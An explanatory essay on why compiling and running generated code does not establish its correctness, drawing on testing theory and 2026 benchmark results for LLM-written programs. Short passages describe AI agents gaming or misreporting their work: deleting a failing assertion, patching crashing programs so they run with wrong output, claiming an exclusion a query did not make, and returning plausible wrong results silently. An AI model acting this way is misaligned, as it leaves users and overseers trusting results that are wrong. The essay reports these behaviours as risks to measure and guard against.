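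Overflow checks detect numbers too large for the space reserved for them. Suppose a Rust programmer fixes the median function by adding the two middle values and halving the sum, using 32-bit whole numbers, which go up to about 2.1 billion. If both middle values are 2 billion, the sum doesn't fit. A debug build, Rust's default during development, stops with an error. In a release build, the sum by default wraps round to a negative number, and the function returns −147,483,648 without reporting an error.

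Trail of Bits describes a related problem in translation. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each converted a C function that adds one to a whole number into the obvious Python version. For the largest number the C type can hold, C leaves the result undefined, while Python returns a larger number. Trail of Bits treats this as a change of meaning that the models missed. That seems a little harsh, because the two versions agree wherever C defines an answer. But if other code relied on a particular compiler wrapping the number round, the Python version would break that code without raising an overflow error.

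Sanitizers and overflow checks work on so many programs because they test rules of the language. No correct C program reads past the end of an array, so AddressSanitizer can use the same check on all of them. The rule that the median of an even-length list is the mean of its two middle values applies only to the median task. A C version of the faulty median function would therefore pass every sanitizer on [1,2,3,4], because it reads an item within the array's bounds.

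An agent repairing the code can also remove a failing assertion instead of fixing the code, so the checks are safer in a file the agent cannot edit.

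## Why passing the filter cannot establish that a program is correct

Adding inputs, sanitizers and a better-equipped sandbox to a compile-and-run filter will help it reject more bad programs, but a pass still won't prove that a program is correct. The filter has no information about the task, no algorithm can answer every question about what programs do, and a finite number of runs usually leaves some inputs untried.

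### The missing specification

Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, define correctness as a relation between a program and a specification. The filter's verdict depends on the program, the input and the machine, but not on the specification. The argument then goes:

1. Whether a program is correct depends on its specification.
2. For a given program, input and machine, the filter gives the same verdict under every specification.
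3. Some programs that pass are correct under one specification and wrong under another.
4. A pass therefore cannot establish that a program is correct.

The median function illustrates the third premise. Its answer of 3 on [1,2,3,4] is wrong for the stated task but would be right if the task were to return the upper of the two middle values. The filter passes the function in either case. A shop that wants the middle price in its catalogue might prefer 3, because none of its products costs 2.5.

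Neither a test suite nor the compile-and-run filter takes the specification as an input. Staats and colleagues define every oracle as a rule that accepts or rejects a program on a test, with no separate place for the specification. But whoever writes a test suite works out the expected answers from the task. For example, the expected answer on [1,2,3,4] is 2.5 in a suite for the median and 3 in a suite for the upper middle value. Nobody adapts the compile-and-run filter to the task, so it applies the same rule to a median function and a chess program.

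The filter does check part of the specification, because nearly every specification includes an unwritten requirement not to crash. Barr and colleagues point out an exception, which is that a crash can be the desired behaviour in a system designed to find crashes. A crash is therefore good evidence that a program is wrong, but a program that doesn't crash can still violate every other requirement.

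Staats and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts every correct result, and sound if every result it accepts is correct. They note that an older definition of an oracle required only completeness, so an oracle that accepts everything would satisfy it. The run check is nearly complete, though it can reject a correct program when, for example, a library is missing. It is far from sound, and for programs that never crash it is no better than accepting everything.

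The language model, unlike the filter, had the task description when it wrote the program. If the model usually gets similar tasks right, a user already has good reason, before the filter runs, to expect a correct program. Passing the filter shows only one further thing, that the program didn't crash.

### No algorithm works for every program

Even if a specification is written in a formal language that a computer can process, no tool can correctly decide for every program whether it meets that specification. This follows from a theorem that Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*.

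In its usual modern form, Rice's theorem covers every non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. It concerns what programs compute if any two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. Returning the median of every list of numbers meets both conditions. The theorem doesn't cover containing the word `sorted`, which is a property of the program's text that a simple search can decide. The compile check can always give an answer because it also works on the text, applying rules about grammar, names and types.

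The proof uses the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Now suppose a tool could always decide whether a function computes the median correctly. To find out whether some program `p` stops on an input `x`, one could write this function and give it to the tool:

```python
def candidate(xs):
    p(x)
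    return correct_median(xs)
```

`candidate` runs `p` on `x`, ignores the result and then computes the median correctly. (If `p` might crash, a handler can catch the exception.) If `p` stops, `candidate` is a correct median function, though perhaps a slow one. If `p` runs forever, `candidate` is wrong because it never returns anything. The tool's answer about `candidate` would therefore reveal whether `p` stops on `x`. No algorithm can determine this for every `p` and `x`, so the tool cannot exist.

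The same argument works for other properties. If a program that never returns lacks the property, any program that has it can take the place of `correct_median`. If a program that never returns has the property, the argument uses the opposite property instead, because a tool that decides one also decides the other.

Rice proved the result for sets of numbers that programs list, using the problem of recognising programs that list nothing. He also stated the conclusion more strongly, saying that no general method can obtain *any* information about such a set from the program that lists it.

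A tool that decided whether programs crash on any input would face the same difficulty. The run check avoids it by testing only whether one run ended normally within a time limit, such as five seconds.

### Programs that an algorithm can decide

Rice's theorem still allows proofs about individual programs. Rice wrote that there will be special methods for particular functions. The input [1,2,3,4] is enough to show that the faulty median function is wrong, and formal verification can prove a particular median function correct.

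Some restricted languages also have general algorithms. For example, an algorithm can decide whether two regular expressions (patterns for searching text) match exactly the same strings. The standard theory covers only basic regular expressions, without the extensions that many programming languages add.

Requiring every program to stop does not avoid this result. Rice showed that it still holds for functions that always return a value. It even holds for primitive recursive functions, roughly those that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start. For example, a median function could first simulate another program for as many steps as the list has items, then return 0 if that program has stopped and the correct median otherwise. This function always finishes, but it is correct on every list only if the other program never stops.

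Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to them. An algorithm could track a program's states until the program either stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would mean it would loop forever. But this is impractical, because the number of possible states of a single kilobyte of memory has more than 2,400 digits.

Any automatic checker for a general-purpose language must accept some wrong programs, reject some correct ones, or sometimes give no answer. Milner's type checker rejects some correct ones. For everyday generated code, this limit is probably a smaller problem than the lack of a formal specification. Most requests are for fairly ordinary programs, and the user usually has neither a specification nor the time to write one.

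### What finitely many runs leave open

A program can be tested on every input only if it accepts few enough of them. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered testing every input to a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. The 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right. He concluded that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

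A thousand processor cores, each doing a billion multiplications a second, could now finish that particular test in about five hours. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay about Dijkstra's remark, objects that trying every input proves a function correct if the number of inputs is finite. Even when it is infinite, testing can prove that a function works for every date within 10,000 years of today. A fast function could process those roughly 7.3 million dates in seconds.

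The essay is right, but most functions accept far more inputs than that. A function that computes the median of a list has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs even if we count only lists of four 32-bit whole numbers. The same thousand cores would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them. Dijkstra's conclusion applied to testing a mechanism as a black box. He also argued that programmers should use a program's structure to show that it is correct.

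Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that tests can show the absence of errors under certain conditions. Their theorem concerns a criterion for choosing tests, such as running every line at least once. A criterion is *reliable* if the program passes either all the test sets that meet it or none of them. It is *valid* if, whenever the program is wrong, at least one test set that meets it reveals an error. If a program passes one test set chosen by a criterion that is both reliable and valid, the program is correct. If it were wrong, it would fail at least one such test set because the criterion is valid, and therefore all of them because the criterion is reliable.

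The difficulty is in showing that a criterion has both properties. For the faulty median function, consider three possible criteria:

| Criterion | Reliable | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| One list of odd length | Yes, every such list passes | No, no such list reveals the error |
| One non-empty list of any length | No, some pass and some fail | Yes, [1,2,3,4] reveals the error |
| One even-length list with different middle values | Yes, every such list fails | Yes, every such list reveals the error |

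The last criterion works, but choosing it almost requires knowing what the error is. Goodenough and Gerhart also show by example that running every statement or every path through a program is usually not enough. The median function has one statement and one path, so the list [3,1,2] covers both, and the function returns the right answer for that list.

Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, reports a proof that no procedure can produce, for every program, a set of tests that is sure to reveal an error if the program has one. Such a set always exists, because a single input on which the program fails is enough if the program is wrong, and any input is enough if it is correct. The difficulty is finding the set without already knowing whether and where the program fails. Howden also identifies certain classes of programs and errors for which testing paths does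 work.

### How many clean runs are enough

Random testing can't prove that a program is correct, but it can put a likely upper bound on how often the program fails. Let *p* be the probability that the program gives a wrong result on an input drawn at random from those it will receive in use. A single run gives a correct result with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent runs all give correct results with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is the probability that the test misses the error.

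To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, one needs enough clean runs to make (1 − *p*)ⁿ at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small:

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
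| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

A run counts as clean only if a person or another program has checked that its output is right. Even if the output is checked, a filter that runs a program once can show with 95% confidence only that the program fails on fewer than 95% of inputs.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe such a test for a nuclear reactor's protection system. The system was allowed to fail at most once in every 1,000 times the reactor needed to shut down. The reactor's owner planned to simulate 5,000 realistic emergencies without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99% confidence that the system met this target. The target was fairly modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simpler backup system without software.

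Aircraft software often has to meet much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. For a system that received only one input a month, 16 days of testing would be enough if each test took a tenth of a second, but flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second.

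Butler and Finelli also considered fixing each bug that testing revealed and predicting how much the program would improve. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

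### Which inputs to draw

All these numbers hold only if the test inputs resemble the inputs in actual use. For the median function, suppose half the test lists have an even length and two different middle values. Then *p* is 0.5, and five checked runs have about a 3% chance of missing the error. But if every test list contains seven daily temperatures, *p* is zero, and no number of runs will reveal the error. The function works for weekly data. If the user later switches to monthly data, it can give a wrong median in any month with 28 or 30 days.

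Hamlet (1985) criticises the assumption in more detail in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*. Developers often don't know how people will use a program, and inputs drawn uniformly at random can be very unrealistic. Radar signals and payroll files, for example, have structure that random data lacks. In some large programs, nearly every input is a special case, so success on one is little evidence of success on the others.

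Hamlet adds that random inputs to a program may not be random by the time they reach its inner parts. One routine might receive the same value every time, however many inputs the tester draws. Hamlet compares this to using a magnet to draw balls from an urn of brass and steel ones, which would never pick up a brass ball.

Hamlet also complains that the required number of tests doesn't depend on the size of the program. The formula requires only 45 tests without a failure for 90% confidence in a 95% success rate, which seemed far too few to Hamlet. That would be too few to show that a program contained no errors, but the formula gives only an upper limit on how often the program fails in use. A huge program may rarely fail if people use it in one simple way, but the limit no longer holds if they start to use it differently.

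The calculation also assumes that the program stays the same and that one run doesn't affect the next. Littlewood and Wright offer a method for deciding how much more testing is needed after a test fails and somebody fixes the fault. If the failure came on the 1,000th emergency, their method would require another 5,635 clean runs, more than the original test, because an early failure suggests the software is less reliable. They assume that the fix doesn't introduce a serious new fault, which is optimistic when an agent is rewriting the code.

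A bad system will eventually pass if the test is repeated enough times. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each run has only a 1% chance of passing 4,603 runs in a row. But if that 4,603-run test is repeated independently 100 times, the chance of at least one pass is 63%. A developer who generates many candidate programs and keeps the first to pass takes a similar risk.

### Every run needs a judge

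The median function can run on three million lists without crashing and return the wrong answer on half of them. If nobody checks the answers, the formula gives an upper bound only on the probability of a crash.

Checking a program's outputs by hand can take longer than running the program. To show with 95% confidence that a median function fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 lists, a tester needs 2,995 randomly chosen lists with no failures. If a person needs 30 seconds to work out each median, checking them takes about 25 hours. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000, the test needs about three million lists, which would take 25,000 hours to check, or more than 12 years of full-time work. People also make mistakes, and if the checker overlooks half the wrong answers, the test for 1 in 1,000 needs 5,990 lists instead of 2,995.

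Testing a program requires an oracle, which is a way to tell whether its output is correct, and the difficulty of getting one is called the oracle problem. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if working out the right answers is too difficult in practice. Her examples include programs that people write because they don't know the answer, and nobody could check a program like that, such as a new climate simulation, by hand.

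Barr and colleagues describe ways to reduce the work of judging test results, such as removing unnecessary tests, shortening those that remain, and choosing inputs that look familiar. In one set of experiments, people judged results faster and more accurately when the inputs were readable strings instead of random characters. Researchers have also paid online workers to judge outputs. This was feasible, but the workers needed a specification, in the form of enough documentation to know what the program should do.

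An automatic oracle avoids the manual work, but someone has to build it. A second program that computes the median could check three million lists in minutes, though it may contain errors of its own. Other checks don't require knowing the right answers and test only for inconsistencies between programs or runs.

Looking for crashes is much easier to automate. Barr and colleagues explain that fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of random inputs, works because a program usually shouldn't crash on any input. A tester can therefore run millions of inputs without knowing the correct output for any of them.

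### Passing is still evidence

A pass is still evidence that a program is correct, because correct programs are more likely to pass than wrong ones. The larger the share of wrong programs that crash, the stronger this evidence is.

Here are two imaginary batches of 100 programs, one from a weaker model and one from a stronger one. For simplicity, the filter rejects no correct programs:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
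|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 83 |
| Crash | 25 | 2 |
| Silently wrong | 15 | 15 |
| Pass the filter | 75 | 98 |
| Share of wrong programs caught | 62.5% | 11.8% |
| Residual error rate | 20% | 15.3% |

The filter is quite useful with the weaker model, where it catches 25 of the 40 wrong programs and raises the share of correct programs from 60% to 80%. With the stronger model, it catches only 2 of 17 wrong programs and raises the share from 83% to 84.7%. The stronger model's passing programs are still more often correct than the weaker model's, but nearly all of that difference comes from the model rather than the filter.

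The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. With the weaker model, the odds that a program is correct are 60 to 40 before the filter runs. All the correct programs pass, but only 15 of the 40 wrong ones do, so a pass multiplies the odds by 40/15, or about 2.7, which raises them to 4 to 1. With the stronger model, 15 of the 17 wrong programs pass, so a pass multiplies the odds by only 17/15, or about 1.1.

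A clean test result therefore gives the probability that a program is correct only when combined with a starting estimate. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992) take a similar approach to failure rates in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*. Their formulas combine random test results with information about the inputs and prior assumptions about how likely the software is to fail.

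Running the programs more times without checking their output would add less and less evidence. If the 15 silently wrong programs never crash on any input, the filter could run each one a million times and still keep all 15. But checking the output of a single run on a list whose median is known could reveal the error.

A pass also becomes weaker evidence if an agent edits each program until it passes. Suppose an agent works on the weaker model's 25 crashing programs, repairs 5 properly, and makes the other 20 run but give wrong answers. All 100 programs now pass, but 35 are wrong, so the residual error rate has risen from 20% to 35%. Because every program passes, a pass no longer helps the user tell correct programs from wrong ones.

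## How often programs that pass are wrong

Published measurements of the share of passing programs that are wrong range from zero to 100%. They vary partly because models do better at some tasks than at others, and partly because researchers define "passing" and "correct" differently.

### Industrial control programs

A programmable logic controller is a small computer that controls a machine such as a pump or a conveyor belt. It works in scans, and in each one it reads its sensors, runs its program once and updates its outputs. CycleBench, the benchmark in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, has 301 programming tasks for such controllers.

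Each task comes with a description, a hidden reference program and one or more sequences of inputs. Two control engineers checked the descriptions against the reference programs. The evaluator runs the generated program and the reference program on the same inputs, with a simulated clock, and compares every output after every scan. The generated program fails if any output differs. Most tasks are small, and the median task has two inputs, two outputs, a 29-line reference program and 15 scans.

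Eight models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, attempted every task by direct prompting and through adapted versions of three published systems that repair compile errors. Of the 9,632 attempts, 8,090 (83.99%) compiled and 6,942 (72.07%) behaved correctly, a gap of 11.92 points. So 1,148 of the 8,090 compiled programs were wrong, a residual error rate of 14.2%. Dividing the gap by the pass rate gives the same answer here because a program that doesn't compile can't be correct in this benchmark, so there are no false rejections.

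Running the programs would hardly have lowered that rate. The researchers broke down the failures after compilation for five of the models, and nearly all were programs that ran to the end but gave wrong outputs. Only 0.03% of attempts crashed or failed to start.

Getting more programs to compile didn't produce more correct ones. An adapted version of LLM4PLC, a system that plans a program and then repairs its compile errors, raised the compile rate from 84.93% with direct prompting to 90.53%. The share of correct programs stayed between 74% and 75%, so the share of compiling programs that were wrong rose from 12% to 18%. The original LLM4PLC might do better because it also uses formal verification, which the adapted version left out.

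The gap widens on longer programs. These are the results for direct prompting:

| Length of reference program | Compiled | Correct | Gap in points | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 lines | 90.83% | 87.17% | 3.67 | 4% |
| 21–40 lines | 88.62% | 80.43% | 8.19 | 9% |
| 41–80 lines | 72.92% | 54.63% | 18.29 | 25% |
| More than 80 lines | 72.69% | 48.61% | 24.07 | 33% |

Between the two longest groups, the compile rate barely changes, but the share of correct programs falls by six percentage points. Only 27 of the tasks have reference programs of more than 80 lines, and the longest has 170, so the benchmark can't show what happens with programs of several thousand lines.

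### Wrong outputs that disappear before the end

One CycleBench task asks for a shift register, a row of memory cells that pass their values along. When a signal arrives, a new value enters the first of four cells and each old value moves one place. The reference program updates the last cell first, so that each value moves on before another overwrites it. GPT-4o's program starts at the front. In outline, it does this:

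```
Q0 := D0;
Q1 := Q0;
Q2 := Q1;
Q3 := Q2;
```

By the second line, `Q0` already holds the new value, which then spreads to all four cells. In the benchmark's test, a command fills the cells with 1111 at scan 11. A 0 enters at scan 12, and the cells read 0000 when they should read 0111. Three outputs are off during scans 12 and 13 when they should be on. At scan 14 a reset clears both programs' cells, and the outputs agree from then on. The program compiles, finishes normally and ends with the right outputs despite the earlier error.

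With direct prompting, the five models produced 157 programs that ran to the end with a wrong output somewhere, and 144 of them matched the reference program again after a mismatch. Checking only the final scan missed 98 of the 157, which would have lowered the measured error rate among programs that ran to the end from 11.6% to 4.4%. Checking every fifth scan, plus the first and last, missed 34, though this number ranged from 19 to 44 depending on the scan at which the count started.

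### Choosing the best of five programs

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* also proposes CycleGen, a method for generating these programs. The model first writes a few tests from the task description. It then writes five candidate programs in a separate context, without seeing the tests. Candidates that fail the compiler's first stage get one attempt at repair. CycleGen runs the remaining candidates on the tests and returns the one with the best results.

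This raised the share of correct programs from 74.63% to 83.31% but used about nine times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Most of the gain, 5.3 points, came from writing five candidates and taking the first that passed the compiler's first stage. Repair and testing together added 3.4 points.

CycleGen produced more correct programs than direct prompting, but it also raised the compile rate, to 94.89%. With both methods, about 12% of the programs that compiled were wrong. One reason may be that the models' own tests were often wrong. In a trial of 138 sets of tests, the reference program passed only 75.

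### Scientific programs on different hardware

When a model translates an existing program, the translation's output can be checked against the original's. Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues (2026), in *Kaizen*, used 16 scientific programs written in CUDA, a system for programming NVIDIA's graphics chips. Three small models (7 to 13 billion parameters), specially trained for this kind of translation, translated the programs' core calculations into OpenMP, which runs on hardware from many manufacturers.

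The Kaizen tool made many variants of each program through changes that don't affect its behaviour, such as renaming a variable. After the models had translated the variants, Kaizen ran the originals and the translations on automatically generated inputs. A translation counted as correct only if it matched the original on every input.

The largest model's translations of a vector cross product all compiled and were correct. Its translations of a Winograd convolution, a fast calculation used in image recognition, compiled 94% of the time but were never correct. The faulty version used the same number for both the row and the column, so it filled in only the diagonal of its output. For a program that estimates values between points on a map, two models' translations each compiled 99% of the time, but one model's were correct 47% of the time and the other's were always correct.

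A translation that doesn't compile is certainly unusable, so Ludwig and colleagues go too far in concluding that compiling provides no signal about correctness. For 14 of the 16 programs, one of the models never produced anything that compiled. The percentages they report for compiling and for correctness also come from different batches of variants. For one program, 12% of translations compiled and 48% were correct, which would be impossible in a single batch. Subtracting one percentage from the other is therefore unsafe, although a score of zero correct is hard to misread.

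One of the programs simulates nerve cells, which can't fire again for a short time after each spike. At every step, the line `ref_time -= dt` counts down the waiting time. Kaizen had inserted two unused variables just before that line. The model removed them, but it also removed the countdown. The translation compiled, ran and matched the original on all three of the developers' inputs, the largest of which simulated 500,000 cells for 50 steps.

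It then failed on two generated inputs, one with only 1,280 cells and a single step. The single-step failure shows that the simulation doesn't always have to run for long before the error appears, although Ludwig and colleagues suggest that the error needs time to build up. None of the neuron model's 393 translations was correct on every input, though all of the largest language model's translations compiled. Errors in the original CUDA program may explain part of that result, since it failed on some inputs that the translations handled correctly, a complication that doesn't affect the Winograd program.

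Translating whole programs was much harder. Of 47 programs, the best model produced 13 translations that compiled, and 7 of those were correct.

### Logic, constraints and plans

Models also write problems in formal languages for a solver, a program that searches for a solution meeting every constraint it is given. A timetable, for example, becomes a list of constraints. If the model leaves one out, the solver can return a schedule that breaks it.

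Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, sorted such failures by whether the code ran. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote code for logic puzzles, constraint problems and robot planning, with one attempt at a time and no repairs:

| Field | Attempts | Wrong, did not run | Wrong, but ran | Residual error rate |
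|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 5,020 | 131 | 957 | 19.6% |
| Constraints | 346 | 134 | 86 | 40.6% |
| Planning | 600 | 0 | 187 | 31.2% |

The filter is most useful for constraint problems, where it catches 134 of 220 wrong programs. Yet the error rate among programs that pass is also highest for these problems, because so few of the attempts were right to begin with. In planning, the filter catches no wrong programs. Vaccarino and colleagues also gave the models the solver's error messages so that they could repair their code. This added 10.7 points of accuracy in constraints and made almost no difference in logic or planning, where hardly any wrong programs produced a message.

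The planning figure needs correcting because 116 of the 187 failures came from errors in the benchmark. A template had put the robot's name where its position should have been, giving sentences such as "The robot is at tile robot1", and had reversed the descriptions of which tiles were next to each other. The models copied these mistakes into their code. Without the affected attempts, the residual error rate in planning is 14.7%. The benchmark's generator had failed without raising an error in half of its 6,172 floor-tile problems, and nobody noticed because software both wrote the questions and marked the answers.

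The other two rates may be too low. A logic puzzle has only three possible answers (true, false or uncertain), so faulty code can give the right one by luck. Some constraint problems count as solved if the solver finds any solution to the model's version. In *ReLoop*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a gap of roughly 90 points for optimization models, where the solver looks for the best solution.

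How often the answers are wrong also depends on the language the model writes in. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 scheduling, packing and similar problems, with 4,577 sets of data to solve. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote some of its programs in plain Python, designing the search itself, and others in MiniZinc, a language for stating constraints. The Python programs returned an answer in the right format 78.1% of the time, and 18.8% of those answers were wrong. The MiniZinc programs did so 56.5% of the time, and 7.6% of their answers were wrong. Python still solved more overall, 63.4% against 52.2%, so a user who can check answers might prefer it, while one who can't might be safer with MiniZinc.

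### Database queries and data analysis

In *SQL-RewriteBench* (2026), models rewrote 180 database queries, and each new query had to give the same result as the old one. DeepSeek-V4 produced 171 queries that ran, of which 44 (26%) were wrong. Of those 44, 37 returned the right number of rows with the wrong contents, so counting rows would not have revealed the errors. Far fewer of Kimi-K2.5's queries ran (60%), often because the model had left placeholders in the text, but only about 10% of those that ran were wrong.

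GPT-5.5 did far better than either. It wrote 178 queries that ran, and 171 of them gave the right result, so only 3.9% were wrong. But 121 of the 171 were slower than the queries they replaced, so most of GPT-5.5's queries would fail a specification that also required the new query to be no slower.

*ErrorLLM* (2026) reports that two checks based on execution detected only 2.95% and 6.50% of the wrong queries that GPT-4o wrote for BIRD, a standard benchmark. Every query the checks flagged was wrong.

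A small project on Chicago's crime database had a lower error rate. In *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026), explicit rules in the prompt helped raise the share of valid queries from 67.1% to 99.0%. In each run, four to six of the 96 questions still got a wrong result, mostly because the agent read an ambiguous question differently or used different logic. The agent's retry loop couldn't fix these queries because they ran without errors.

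An agent has more chances to go wrong in data analysis because it may have to combine several files before it calculates anything. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examines 580 runs in which DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own plans, scored zero. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent returned a wrong result that looked normal and didn't report a problem. One operation produced a tidy 25-row table in which the rows didn't correspond properly.

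That figure describes only failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often programs that run are wrong. In the *Text2Vis* results for charts, at least 54% of GPT-4o's programs that ran came with a wrong answer, which gives a rough estimate of that rate. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones probably do better.

### Working code with security flaws

A program can do everything its user wants and still be open to attack. In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov published tests of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 200 coding tasks, each with a specific security flaw to avoid. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that the models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw.

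Checkmarx, which sells software for finding such flaws, paid for the study. The company says it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions. It has an interest in the result, but Kabanov used two existing benchmarks, which limits how much a sponsor could bias it. Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* gives 24% to 36% as the secure share of the *working* code, but Lagonsin gives the same range as the secure share of all answers. Under either reading, between 57% and 76% of the working programs contained the flaw.

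Ordinary runs rarely reveal these flaws, even when the attack needs no unusual input. Suppose an online shop has a function that returns an invoice when given its number, without checking who is asking. Any customer can read another's invoice by entering its number, but the flaw won't show in runs where customers request only their own invoices. A test suite will also miss it unless it includes a test for the attack. Similarly, a patch can pass a repository's own tests and still be wrong because none of them checks for the error.

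One of Kabanov's benchmarks, SusVibes, places agents in open-source projects that once had a real vulnerability. In a presentation of the benchmark, Zhao reports that the agent with the most working solutions solved 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% securely. Telling agents which type of weakness to avoid raised the secure share by only about 3 points, and sometimes lowered the share of working solutions by as much as 7 points.

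The models often had the relevant knowledge. Lagonsin describes cases in which a model's planning notes included the exact defence but its code did not. A general instruction to follow good security practice added only 1 to 8 points on the repository tasks. Making the model list possible attacks before writing code raised the share of secure, working answers to between 43% and 49%. A separate security review afterwards brought it to between 47% and 56%, with four to five times as much computation. An earlier generation of models solved only 44% to 61% of the tasks, so the newer ones write much more working code, but security hasn't improved as much.

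### Kinds of semantic error

Nogueira and colleagues note that researchers first sorted these errors mostly by reading failed programs one at a time. For database queries, a 2024 taxonomy described in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) had two categories: choosing the wrong tables or columns, and choosing the right ones but getting the logic wrong. A 2025 analysis of 4,602 wrong queries expanded this to 29 types. Among those queries, table and column errors caused over 80% of the failures to run. This is expected, because a query that names a nonexistent column crashes, while one that uses the wrong existing column or the wrong logic usually runs.

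The faulty median function has a logic error because it reads the right list but has no rule for lists of even length. Missing conditions and steps occur in every field, and the line missing from the neuron program is one example. Wang and colleagues examined 750 wrong answers in detail and attributed 38% to constraints in a long description that the model had left out. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a particularly misleading version of this error, in which an agent may write that it excluded trial accounts from a total when its query counted them.

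Another 16% of the errors in Wang and colleagues' audit came from the model solving a more famous problem instead of the one it was given. In the travelling purchaser problem, a buyer has to visit only enough markets to get everything on a list, but the model wrote code for a tour of every market. A similar error that is much harder to spot is a medical query that selects patients by the date of their visit instead of their diagnosis.

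Vague requests seem to cause many of these misreadings. Hill, Chorasiya and colleagues (2026), in *BIRD-Persona*, worded the same database tasks both in business language and in technical language that named the tables and columns. Averaged over nine models, 56.1% of SQL queries were correct with the business wording and 88.9% with the technical wording. For Python analysis code, the figures were 49.4% and 76.6%. The technical wording also specified details such as how to treat ties and missing values, which left less open to interpretation.

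Some programs contain the right steps in the wrong order, as the shift register does. Another CycleBench program controls a light with a motion sensor. It runs its timer before giving the timer the sensor's latest reading, so the light comes on one scan late.

A wrong bound makes a loop stop too early or too late. One translation in Kaizen had to fill 768 columns, but its loop stopped at 128, the number of parallel threads, and left 640 columns empty. The translation would have worked on inputs with 128 columns or fewer.

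The boundaries between these categories are fuzzy. For CycleBench, one reviewer classified all 157 failures, attributing 43 to the way the program updated its outputs, 35 to arithmetic or boundaries, and 25 to timing or the order of calls. A second reviewer classified a sample of 40 and chose the same category for 33. The percentages show which errors are common, but small differences between them mean little.

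### Why the rates cannot be combined

An average of these results would have no clear meaning as a residual error rate for generated code. For example, Vaccarino and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested code in MiniZinc, but the residual error rate was 40.6% in one study and between 7% and 12%, depending on the model, in the other. The studies used different models and problems, and Wang and colleagues allowed up to four rounds of repair. They also counted sets of data, so one good program could supply dozens of correct answers.

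An average also depends on how many times researchers repeat each experiment. Across Vaccarino and colleagues' three fields, 82.3% of the wrong programs ran. But 5,020 of the 5,966 attempts were in logic, because the researchers ran each puzzle three to five times per model. Weighting the three fields equally would lower the figure to 76%.

Results from different generations of models are hard to combine even within one benchmark. With direct prompting on CycleBench, GPT-5.5 had a lower residual error rate than GPT-4o (12.7% against 13.8%) even though its gap was slightly larger (12.29 points against 11.63), because many more of its programs compiled. A pooled rate would describe neither model and would change whenever somebody added more results from an old one.

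The definition of "correct" varies as well. CycleBench fails a program for one wrong output in one scan, while a logic puzzle needs only the right one of three answers. The rates are best read one at a time:

| Source and programs | Passed | Correct | Residual error rate | What "correct" meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Compilation Is Not Correctness*: industrial control, eight models | 84.0% compiled | 72.1% | 14.2% | Every output matched the reference program after every scan |
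| Ludwig and colleagues: Winograd convolution, largest model | 94% compiled | 0% | 100% | Same output as the original on every generated input |
| Ludwig and colleagues: whole scientific programs, best model | 28% compiled | 15% | 46% | Same output as the original |
| Vaccarino and colleagues: logic | 97.4% ran | 78.3% | 19.6% | Right answer out of true, false and uncertain |
| Vaccarino and colleagues: constraints | 61.3% ran | 36.4% | 40.6% | Right best value, or a solution found |
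| Vaccarino and colleagues: planning, without the faulty questions | 100% ran | 85.3% | 14.7% | Equivalent to the reference problem |
| Wang and colleagues: GPT-5.3-Codex in plain Python | 78.1% gave an answer in the right format | 63.4% | 18.8% | A separate checker accepted the answer |
| *SQL-RewriteBench*: DeepSeek-V4 | 95.0% ran | 70.6% | 25.7% | Same result as the original query |
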